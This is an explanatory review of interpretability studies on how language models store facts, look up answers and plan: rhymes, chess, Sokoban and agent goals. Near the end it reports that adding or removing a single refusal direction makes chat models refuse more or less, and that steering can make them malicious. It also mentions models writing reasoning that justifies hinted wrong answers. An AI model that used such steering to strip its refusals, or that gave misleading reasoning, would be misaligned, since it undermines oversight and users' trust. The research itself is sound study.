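In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that damages the subject of a sentence and then restores internal states from the intact run. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigns a probability of 0.923 to "Seattle" as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this probability to 0.001. The tracing effect of an internal state is the share of the lost probability that restoring that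 state recovers.

Measuring the effect for every token and layer produces a map of where the information is. The map is somewhat blurred because researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once. For MLP layers, the average effect was largest in the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers store facts as key-value pairs. The key is the pattern of neuron activations that the subject produces, and the value is the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream in response.

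They based an editing method, ROME, on this idea. Suppose the matrix W turns the activations k into the layer's output, and v is an output that would make the model give a new answer. The simplest edit of this kind is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

The new matrix maps k exactly to v and gives the same output as before for any pattern at right angles to k. ROME also accounts for the patterns that other subjects usually produce. It worked well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were located where causal tracing had found them.

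However, the claim about MLP layers doesn't hold for every model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked different layers in several model families. Blocking early MLP layers damaged recall most in Llama 3.1 8B and most GPT-style models, but blocking early attention layers did more damage in Llama 3.2 3B and most Qwen models.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

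Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows which layer to edit. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used ROME to replace each with a falsehood at nine different layers. They compared each edit's success with the tracing effect for the same fact and layer. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, edits were slightly less successful where the tracing effect was stronger (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers, edit success and the tracing effect were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

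These figures overstate the contrast. ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain, and much of the effect of layer choice probably comes from that last layer. But they also tried three other editing methods and several other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all combinations, layer choice explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

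Their explanation is that a model accumulates information about a subject over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. They still think causal tracing helps show where the model carries a fact as it processes a sentence. But for most facts, the best weights to edit were in the same few layers, whatever the tracing showed.

Later work has not fully settled the matter. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that write by filling in masked words instead of working from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit (a correlation of 0.98), but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33. These correlations compare layers, not individual facts, so they don't contradict Hase and colleagues. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) argues that causal tracing focuses too much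 on the subject of a sentence, so edits change answers they should leave alone. It proposes selecting individual neurons instead.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) argues that even a very precise edit would be weak evidence of location. Earlier researchers had used probes to find 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that seemed to represent whether an answer was true. Adding a direction at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect. This difference doesn't show that the 16 heads are special, because the direction came from the same activations as the probes and may have been a poor choice for the other heads.

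The paper therefore used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, editing random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and both worked about as well as an edit that could use every head. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were each enough on their own, and probes had not singled out any of the five. Like a patch, an edit can succeed at a place the behaviour doesn't normally depend on.

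### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain how a model recalls one kind of fact, down to the level of neurons. They gave the language model Pythia 2.8B prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by one example about golf. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, and for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. The team acknowledged that some of the model's correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

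The circuit has three stages. Attention heads in the first two layers bring the parts of the name together at its last token. MLP layers then look up the athlete and add information about the sport at that token. Much later, a few heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it. The most important of these heads is in layer 16.

The team simplified the circuit step by step and measured how often it still gave the right sport.

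| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% (by selection) |
| Sport read off with the weights of the head in layer 16 | 98% |
| Also without the rest of the prompt, or attention from layer 2 onwards | up to 94% |
| Also without any MLP layer after layer 6 | 85% |

For names of exactly two tokens, the team could replace the first stage with a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. That left five MLP layers, numbers 2 to 6, which got 86% of a filtered set of these athletes right. This small network was extracted from a language model rather than trained separately, and the team knew exactly what went in and what should come out.

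The sum makes the lookup harder than it sounds. Before a neuron applies its nonlinear function, it takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so its totals for four names obey

Michael Jordan + Tim Duncan = Michael Duncan + Tim Jordan.

If the totals for both real basketball players are positive, the total for at least one of the two invented names must be positive too. A neuron that detects basketball players therefore can't work directly on the sum, and an earlier step has to detect the combination of names.

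### Two hypotheses about the five layers

When the Google DeepMind team cut the connections between the MLP layers, performance dropped significantly, so later layers depend on what earlier ones compute. This is evidence against the simplest hypothesis the team tested, that individual neurons detect whole names and supply everything the model has learned about them. If that were true, all the layers could work in parallel.

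The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and ablated the neurons one at a time. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The effects of ablation were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year he entered the professional league and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

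For a third test, they measured how far a neuron responds to a full name rather than to its parts:

(Michael Jordan) − (other Michaels) − (other Jordans) + (people with neither name).

A neuron active only for the full name scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that adds a point for each matching part scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Neurons that directly affected the model's choice of sport often had positive scores, but typically only about 23% of the score arose in the neuron itself. The rest was already in its input, so most of the combining of names had happened in earlier layers.

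This suggested another hypothesis, that the early layers scramble each name into a code unrelated to the codes for similar names, and the later layers look up the code. The scrambling would solve the problem with Tim Jordan. As some evidence for this, the outputs of most of the MLP layers had lost 60% to 70% of the additive structure. But pure scrambling would treat known and unknown names alike, and the layers produced larger outputs for known ones. A probe should also have been unable to read the sport until the lookup began, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The team rejected the strict version but could neither confirm nor rule out a partial one.

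They did find one neuron, in layer 5, that made some sense. It was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time, and ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External links", and part of its effect was to amplify a signal already there.

Most of the lookup takes place in 5 of the model's 32 layers, so the capability is fairly localized by layer. But those layers contain about 50,000 neurons, and the team could not reduce the lookup to a small set of them, so it is distributed by neuron. The team said they had "mostly failed" to reverse-engineer the five layers. Someone who had measured localization only by layer would have expected an easier problem.

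### Is there anything to find in a lookup table?

After this failure, the Google DeepMind team asked whether the layers had any further structure to explain. Knowing which team LeBron James plays for doesn't help work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for, so a model has to memorize each case, whereas one formula covers every case of modular addition.

Their argument starts from a definition. In a pure memorization task, no property shared by many inputs helps to predict the answer, because a network could use such a property to generalize to new cases. The states inside the network therefore can't represent useful properties of this kind. They can only represent mixtures of individual cases. If a neuron outputs 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, one can describe it as

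3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

and continue through the whole list of athletes. The description is exact, but 50,000 such lists are no easier to understand than a single list of athletes and their sports.

This argument explains why the search for meaningful intermediate steps might fail, but a lookup can still be intelligible. A network with one neuron per athlete would be a lookup table that anyone could read. Training a network to memorize just doesn't favor a readable arrangement. The neurons might also share the work in a structured way. For instance, each might produce a weak prediction, with errors that average out across neurons. The team considered this possibility but saw no efficient way to search all hypotheses of this type.

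Recalling which sport an athlete plays isn't pure memorization either, because some surnames give a clue and a name's cultural origin might too. The team compares such tasks to forming English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but exceptions like "child" have to be memorized. Researchers could hope to find the rules of thumb inside the network, even if the exceptions remain opaque.

The team recommended leaving the inside of the lookup unexplained and studying what it produces. By layer 6, a linear probe can read an athlete's sport from the vector at the end of the name, much as if the model had a ready-made entry for "Michael Jordan". Researchers can then study how later layers use that entry. But without knowing how the lookup works, they can't easily be sure they have found everything it supplies.

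Anthropic researchers followed this approach in 2025, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, with nearly the same prompt and a different model. They traced features using a tool that is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates a model's MLP layers. One path led from "plays" and "sport" to features that make the model more likely to name a sport, and another led from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball. Suppressing the starting features of either path greatly changed the answer but had less effect on the other path, as the explanation predicted. However, they described the step that recognizes Jordan only as "a complex set of mechanisms" and grouped its features into a single box.

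### Single facts and general capabilities

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that this difficulty is specific to individual facts. They reworded each of 1,000 facts so that they had five versions, and checked whether three localization methods gave the same location for each version in GPT-J. On average, the neurons that one method selected for two wordings overlapped by 37.3%. The top three layers from causal tracing overlapped by 32.7%, and the circuits from a third method by 7.2%. (The paper's introduction assigns the figures differently from its main text and results table.)

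Changing the neurons' activations also gave little reason to trust the selection. Doubling the activations of the selected neurons made the right answer more likely for 85.1% of facts, but doubling those of random neurons did so for 72.3%. Setting the selected neurons to zero made the right answer less likely for 72.4% of facts, compared with 82.6% for random neurons.

To locate capabilities, Huang and colleagues scored every neuron by its average contribution over a whole dataset and kept those with extreme scores. They did this separately for two halves of a set of maths problems. In Llama 2 7B, the two selections overlapped by 96.4%, although each contained only about 0.14% of the neurons. They conclude that capabilities, unlike single facts, have a location in the model's parameters.

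The comparison is unfair because each location for a fact comes from one sentence, while each location for maths is an average over about 800 problems. Averaging removes the quirks of individual wordings, so the maths locations would probably look more consistent even if facts and capabilities were equally localized. A better test would average over hundreds of wordings of the same fact.

The lesions also don't show that the neurons are specific to maths. Llama 2 7B scored 0% on the maths problems before the lesion, so its score could not fall. Erasing the maths neurons lowered its score on recognizing emotions by 16 points and on judging film reviews by 37. Huang and colleagues say that these tasks share skills such as comprehension and answering multiple-choice questions, which is plausible but means that the neurons are not specific to maths.

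They have better evidence from training. After one pass through the training data, adjusting only the selected neurons raised the maths score to 24.5%, while adjusting the same number of random neurons left it at zero. But with a larger selection and five passes, adjusting random neurons raised the score to 24.3%, close to the 25.8% from adjusting the selected ones. If the test offered four options per question, the nonzero scores would all be close to the 25% expected from guessing. The five maths heads that Bair and colleagues ablated are much stronger evidence that a capability can have a location.

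### Building a lookup table by hand

Some researchers have recently approached the problem from the other end. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (2025), constructed MLP layers that store a chosen set of facts, instead of trying to decode trained ones. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give a simpler construction. Each fact has a key vector k, for the subject, and a value vector v, for the answer. For an input z, the layer approximates

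v₁(k₁·z)² + v₂(k₂·z)² + v₃(k₃·z)² + …

where k·z measures how much the input overlaps with each key. If the input is Jordan's key, "basketball" gets a weight of 1. A baseball player whose key overlaps with Jordan's by 0.3 adds "baseball" with a weight of only 0.09. Without the squaring, it would be 0.3. These small errors add up when the layer stores many facts, so it needs enough neurons to keep the right answer ahead. It also needs some margin, because attention heads deliver slightly noisy keys.

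Each neuron in this construction multiplies two randomly weighted sums of the input, so it responds to many unrelated facts and doesn't represent any particular concept, such as basketball. Yet the formula and the list of facts together completely explain how the layer works. A lookup table can therefore be spread over all of a layer's neurons and still be interpretable, so distribution alone can't explain why the athlete study failed.

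Swapping these layers also tests location more directly than an ordinary edit does. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) trained a one-layer transformer around a fact-storing MLP, then replaced the MLP with one that held different facts. If the transformer gave the new answers without further training, the facts must have been in the MLP. The transformer did give the new answers, but only after the researchers had removed the residual connections and frozen parts of the attention layer, so that it had to use the MLP's facts instead of memorizing them elsewhere.

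A network that can also learn its embeddings may store the facts in them. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 facts for each. Each subject's vector came to resemble a sum of its answers, one for each type of question, and the MLP selected the answer that matched the question. When the researchers froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded different facts, the MLP often selected the correct new answers. When they kept the subjects' vectors fixed at random values during training, the network had to store the facts in its other weights and needed longer vectors to do so.

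This account also predicts that if the vectors are too short to keep the answers apart, the model will confuse different facts about the same subject. In networks of this kind, 78% to 84% of errors were correct answers to a different question about the right subject.

Ravfogel and colleagues have only correlational evidence for language models. In five such models, probes could often recover an answer from the vector at the end of a subject's name, most accurately between half and four fifths of the way through the layers. This matches what the DeepMind team found after the lookup, but it doesn't explain the lookup itself. In the small networks, each subject is a single token with its own vector. But many people share the tokens "Michael" and "Jordan", so Pythia has to compute the vector for Michael Jordan before anything can select his sport from it.

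*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, in which attention heads send the MLP layers a signal that identifies the sequence, and the MLP layers store what follows. Garcia and colleagues leave open whether the layers of pretrained models work like the ones they built. They prove that, under a mild mathematical condition, any MLP of this type can be written as a sum over its stored examples, with some measure of similarity in place of the squared overlap. But the measure depends on the trained weights, and for Pythia it could be as hard to interpret as the 50,000 neurons.

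## Is planning too diffuse to explain?

Planning means representing later steps and using that representation to shape earlier ones. A chess player who gives up a knight to set up checkmate on the next turn is planning, and so is a poet who chooses a rhyme and then writes a line that leads up to it. Researchers have worked out much of how one game-playing network plans, even though its plans take up most of the network. This counts against the common use of planning as an example of a capability too spread out to explain.

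A probe can sometimes read a later step from a network's activations even when the network isn't planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but producing them takes no planning. For language models, they therefore require two causal effects. A representation of a later word must make the model produce that word (forward planning), and it must also change the words in between so that the later word fits (backward planning). A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas". That representation may well cause it to say "Austin" later, but it probably has no effect on the word "is", which would follow the name of any state. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) similarly separates later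 story events that a probe can decode from events that change when researchers steer the model.

### How a network plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what each move does. Earlier researchers had argued that this type of network plans, partly because its solve rate rose by 4.7% when it processed the opening position ten times before moving.

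The network's memory consists of 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers. A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. To update a square, the network combines the values on that square and its neighbours, using a small table of weights, called a kernel, that is the same everywhere on the board. All three layers run three times before each move, so a change on one square can also affect squares further away.

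Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and found that many store future moves, with separate channels for up, down, left and right. A high value on a square in a "box down" channel means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it down. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, the first two squares on its path are active in the "box down" channels and the next two in the "box right" channels. Short-term channels mostly store moves for the next ten steps, and long-term channels store later moves. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the second box's move until the first box has passed, and then the move passes to a short-term channel.

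The network builds a plan as follows:

1. Kernels that respond to the image of the board activate a few squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. Other kernels extend these fragments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The kernels that continue straight have larger weights than those that turn, so a path tends to turn only when it can't go straight on.
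3. Obstacles produce negative values in the channels, which stop a path from running into a wall. The kernels that extend paths also carry these negative values back along a path that leads nowhere. This prunes its last few steps and lets another path emerge.
4. If a box could go two ways, the short-term channels for the two directions suppress each other on that square until only the stronger one remains active.

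Several interventions support this account. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good paths and removed the kernels that connect the "down" and "right" channels, and both paths stayed active. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending kernels by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level. The account also explains why the network prefers short paths, even though its channels don't represent path length. A shorter path usually connects a box to a target sooner and so suppresses competing paths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this explanation to make the network take the longer of two paths.

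### A plan that fills most of the channels

The table shows how Taufeeque and colleagues classified the 96 channels.

| Content | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future moves of boxes | 20 |
| Future moves of the player | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions combined | 29 |
| The player's next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

They call the 59 channels for boxes, the player and combined paths "path channels". To test whether these hold the plan, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute their values from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

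At the level of channels, then, planning is distributed. Path channels make up 61% of the total, and erasing a random 37 of them (about 63%) does about 72% as much damage as erasing them all, roughly what we would expect if the plan were spread fairly evenly among them. A few channels could still be especially important, though, because a random 37 would probably include most of those.

The plan is readable anyway because a few rules repeat throughout the network. The kernels do the same thing on every square, and the channels for "up" work much like those for "right". Similarly, hundreds of neurons in the modular addition network followed one formula at different frequencies. The planning network's layout also helps, since each channel is a map of the board. Researchers looking for a plan in a language model have no such map, and they can't assume the plan will line up with any component.

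Reading the channels directly worked better than training probes. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the player's move in 86.3% of cases by editing the activations of the box channels, compared with 82.5% for the best earlier probes. For the player's own channels, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were correlated with the plan but didn't cause the moves.

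The explanation is incomplete because nobody knows what the 21 unlabelled channels do, and they may account for part of the 10.5% loss. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one network in detail, but they found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four others they trained separately. By the standards set out earlier, their work provides strong evidence at the level of prediction and a substantial part of a full account.

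### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. It normally combines its network with a search program that tries out many moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which takes a single position and gives each legal move a probability. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 360 attention heads, and it treats the 64 squares much as a language model treats tokens.

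They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, its internal state at h4 should affect that choice, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

Activation patching confirmed this. Jenner and colleagues replaced the state of one square with its state from a slightly altered position. On average, replacing the state of the square where the player's next piece would land (h4 in the example) reduced the odds of the right move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. They excluded the current move's square and the altered square, which matter for other reasons. Replacing the state of the most influential of the remaining 61 squares would have lowered the probability only to about 37%.

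They also found a head in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the current one. The head computes 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting the weight for this connection to zero would have lowered the right move's probability from 50% to 18% or less, and this usually did far more harm than zeroing all the others. Another 78 heads attend to squares that a knight, bishop or rook could reach. The network seems to use them to compute the consequences of the later move, though they probably have simpler functions too.

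A probe could predict, with 92% accuracy, the move the player would make after the opponent's reply. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clearly best line. Jenner and colleagues say they don't have a good understanding of the exact algorithm. They know some of the squares and attention heads that matter, but not how the network evaluates a line.

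Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and their accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than on a random network. Cruz also studied puzzles with two almost equally good lines and found that disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other. This suggests that the network considers alternatives, but Cruz concedes that sophisticated pattern matching might explain the results.

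Look-ahead also turned out to be less localized than the layer-12 head suggested. That head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. The opponent makes such a capture in 83% of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, compared with 47% before they filtered the puzzles for difficulty. When the three moves all went to different squares, Cruz found no single head with a strong effect. A different head in layer 12 was more important in positions that didn't lead to checkmate. The result for the first head therefore applies to one kind of position. In others, look-ahead may be spread over more heads, or backups may hide the effect of changing one.

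### Solutions that later layers override

Even a complete explanation of Leela's look-ahead wouldn't always predict its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move the network would choose if the layers after a given point added nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output didn't. In 45.6% of these "forgotten" puzzles, the solution led to checkmate.

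The look-ahead itself seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. Probes could predict the player's next move in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of solved puzzles, and the connection in the layer-12 head still mattered. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the network still favoured the solution after its last attention step, so the final MLP layer must have overridden it.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safe play in the late layers. About 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the solution with a quiet move. To test this, they steered layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles and raised the solve rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%.

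This is good evidence that the preference for safety contributes to the errors, but the steered model also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Bolder play suits puzzles because they often require sacrifices, so it might explain some of the gains on the forgotten puzzles too, rather than the restoration of suppressed solutions.

The training objective doesn't explain the errors. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of the search program, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move an average weight of 93.1%. They suggest that the network learned a preference that works in most games and also applies it in rare positions where it doesn't work. Predicting the network's move would require understanding both this preference and the look-ahead, and they haven't described how the network implements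 the preference.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce one token at a time, but some select a rhyming word well before they reach it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The wording in the middle of the line changed along with the rhyme, so the example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. However, the evidence came from a few examples in a model whose weights are not public.

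In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same process in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. To test whether the models used it there, Ma and Rui patched in activations from a line with a different ending. In one example, they replaced the activations for "She felt a sudden sense of fright" with those for the same line ending in "fear", and the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

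The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also represented the rhyme there, but changing it had almost no effect, so they seem to get the rhyme from the rhyming word itself when it is needed. The information at the line break may just be a by-product of attention to the previous word. Someone who used only probes would have concluded that all three models store a plan in the same place.

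In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme reaches the line break through a few attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching single heads, or the top two or three together, had no measurable effect. Patching the top five switched 46% of completions to the other rhyme. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads picked up from the last word, 57% switched, which is about 90% of the 63% that switched when they replaced the whole state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

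The jump probably means that the heads back one another up. Once researchers test them together, this part of planning looks highly localized. But Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure runs from 48% to 78%. The five heads also explain only how the rhyme gets from one token to the next line, not how the model finds words that lead up to it.

### Why researchers disagree about rhymes

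In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached the much broader conclusion that implicit planning is universal in language models. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, steering each from one rhyme to another at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which agrees with Ma and Rui's result.

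Steering the last word doesn't prove that a model plans, because it might only change the word that the model later refers back to. Maar and colleagues also tested whether the second line leads up to its rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. One line steered towards rhymes in "-ight" read "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", which still strongly suggests "light" when that word is removed. In all the models, unsteered lines led back to the original rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines led to the new rhyme at similar rates.

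Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they changed the features for the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme. But the steered second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The largest models usually began the second line with little planning. Near its end, other features made them attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound.

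Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering towards the new rhyme while they compared the two lines, so the model had the rhyme available in both cases and might not have needed a hint from the line. Maar and colleagues removed the rhyme, which makes a weak hint easier to detect. Hanna and Ameisen's method of finding rhyme features also missed many of them. The two sets of results are compatible if these models plan a few words ahead near the end of a line but rarely plan the whole line. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that fit this pattern, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

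Hanna and Ameisen found clearer planning in a simpler task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it says "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when "an" was correct. In that model, features for "accountant" activate other features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped the model on examples it had got wrong. These effects became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze the features in between, as expected if the "accountant" features act through them.

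The mechanism for "a" and "an" differs from the one for rhymes. Maar and colleagues also found different heads for rhymes and for answers to questions, and Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn separate planning abilities rather than one general mechanism. Planning as a whole could therefore look diffuse even if each kind of planning depends on a few parts of the model. Similarly, Lashley's maze task could seem to involve the whole cortex because it drew on several senses.

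But finding those few parts leaves much unexplained. In four couplets by Gemma2 9B, two heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the next word. These heads move information about the rhyme to the position where the model uses it, and MLP layers 30 to 39 then turn it into particular words. Maar and colleagues don't explain how those layers do this. Researchers studying arithmetic and facts also found it easier to describe how heads move information than what the MLP layers compute from it.

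### Longer tasks and agents

The plans in these experiments are short. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break, and the chess network's look-ahead fades by the seventh move. Agents, models that take many actions to complete a task, may need to pursue a goal for thousands of tokens. Two studies from November 2026 looked at somewhat longer tasks.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, gave a 64-layer coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, lists of two to four small programming tasks. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next task, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They inserted this output into a separate run of the model and asked what operation it was performing. The answer matched the upcoming code about 60% of the time when the output was taken at the end of the preceding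 line, and over 90% when it was taken three tokens before the task's code began. When they took the output at that later point in a Python program and inserted it into a C++ program, it usually made the model write code for the same task in C++.

These heads were sufficient for the model to do the next task but not necessary. The model still worked well when the researchers blocked all the other heads from layer 20 upwards, about 93% of the total, from attending to the task description. Blocking only these 122 heads did little harm, because other heads could take their place. Performance fell sharply only when the researchers blocked a larger set of 250.

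A transformer also can't carry a goal from token to token for long. If it formed the goal in layer 50 of 64 and passed it on with each new token, every step would use up at least one layer, so none would be left after 14 tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading the task description and compares it with the code it has written so far. When they changed what the heads read from the description partway through a task, the model switched to a different task, which supports their proposal.

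If this account also holds for agents, much of a long plan may be in the text rather than in the model's activations. That would make part of the plan easy to read, but this experiment can't show how a model comes up with a plan, because the prompt already listed the steps. The text may also be misleading, as Maar and colleagues cite evidence that when a prompt hints at a wrong answer, models often write reasoning that justifies it. In such cases the model has effectively chosen its answer before writing the steps, and the steps don't reveal how it reached that answer.

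Agents can also represent a better action than the one they take. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan et al., 2026) tested three models on finding a path through a 5-by-5 grid and on a simulated shopping website. On the grid, the agent could see only the neighbouring squares but kept a record of what it had seen. Luo and colleagues trained probes to rank the available actions by how good their consequences would be, then compared the rankings with the actions the agents took.

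| | Probe right, agent wrong | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34–58% | 0.1–2% |
| Shopping | 40–44% | 8–13% |

The ranges cover the three models. On the grid, the agents often moved back and forth between the same squares even though their activations contained enough information to choose better moves. However, the probe may have computed the better moves itself from the map, which was also easy to read from the activations. Luo and colleagues did find that the probe still worked when the agent had to go around an obstacle, where moving towards the goal would have failed.

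*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports a similar gap when models judge whether a proposed answer to a planning problem is valid. On average, probes were right 66% of the time and the models' own answers 50%. In 32% of all cases, the probe was right and the model was wrong. The size of the gap varied by task, and on some kinds of task the probes also made many mistakes. The models' failures on those tasks are harder to attribute to how they use what they represent, because they may not have represented the right judgement at all.

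Luo and colleagues also tried to make the agents act on the values that the probes found. Steering along the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects. Steering along a direction based on the difference between the model's activations for good and bad actions worked better, raising Qwen2.5-32B's average score on the shopping task from 0.358 to 0.452. As in Sokoban, the pattern that best predicted the plan was not the best one for changing behaviour.

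These agents are weak planners, which limits what we can learn from them about stronger ones. The best of the three models reached the goal on only 58% of the 5-by-5 maps. A more capable agent might make better use of what it represents, or it might plan in a way that these methods miss. Neither of the November studies examined an agent that had to devise its own plan and pursue it for hours.

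## Do refusal and broad misalignment depend on one internal direction?

Researchers can make a chat model refuse requests, or make it malicious, by adding a single direction to its activations. This is surprising because refusals, and the malicious answers of a badly trained model, can occur on almost any subject. Behaviour this general seems likely to involve the whole model, as planning once did.

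A direction like this gives researchers a compact lever, meaning a simple change that reliably alters the model's behaviour. They can have this lever without a compact mechanism, which would be a short explanation of what determines the activations along that direction and how later parts of the model turn them into an answer.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. Strengthening it makes models refuse even harmless requests, and weakening it makes them refuse less often. The study was about harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are incomplete, need abilities they lack, or assume the model has a body.

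In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each kind and measured the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most cosines were between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

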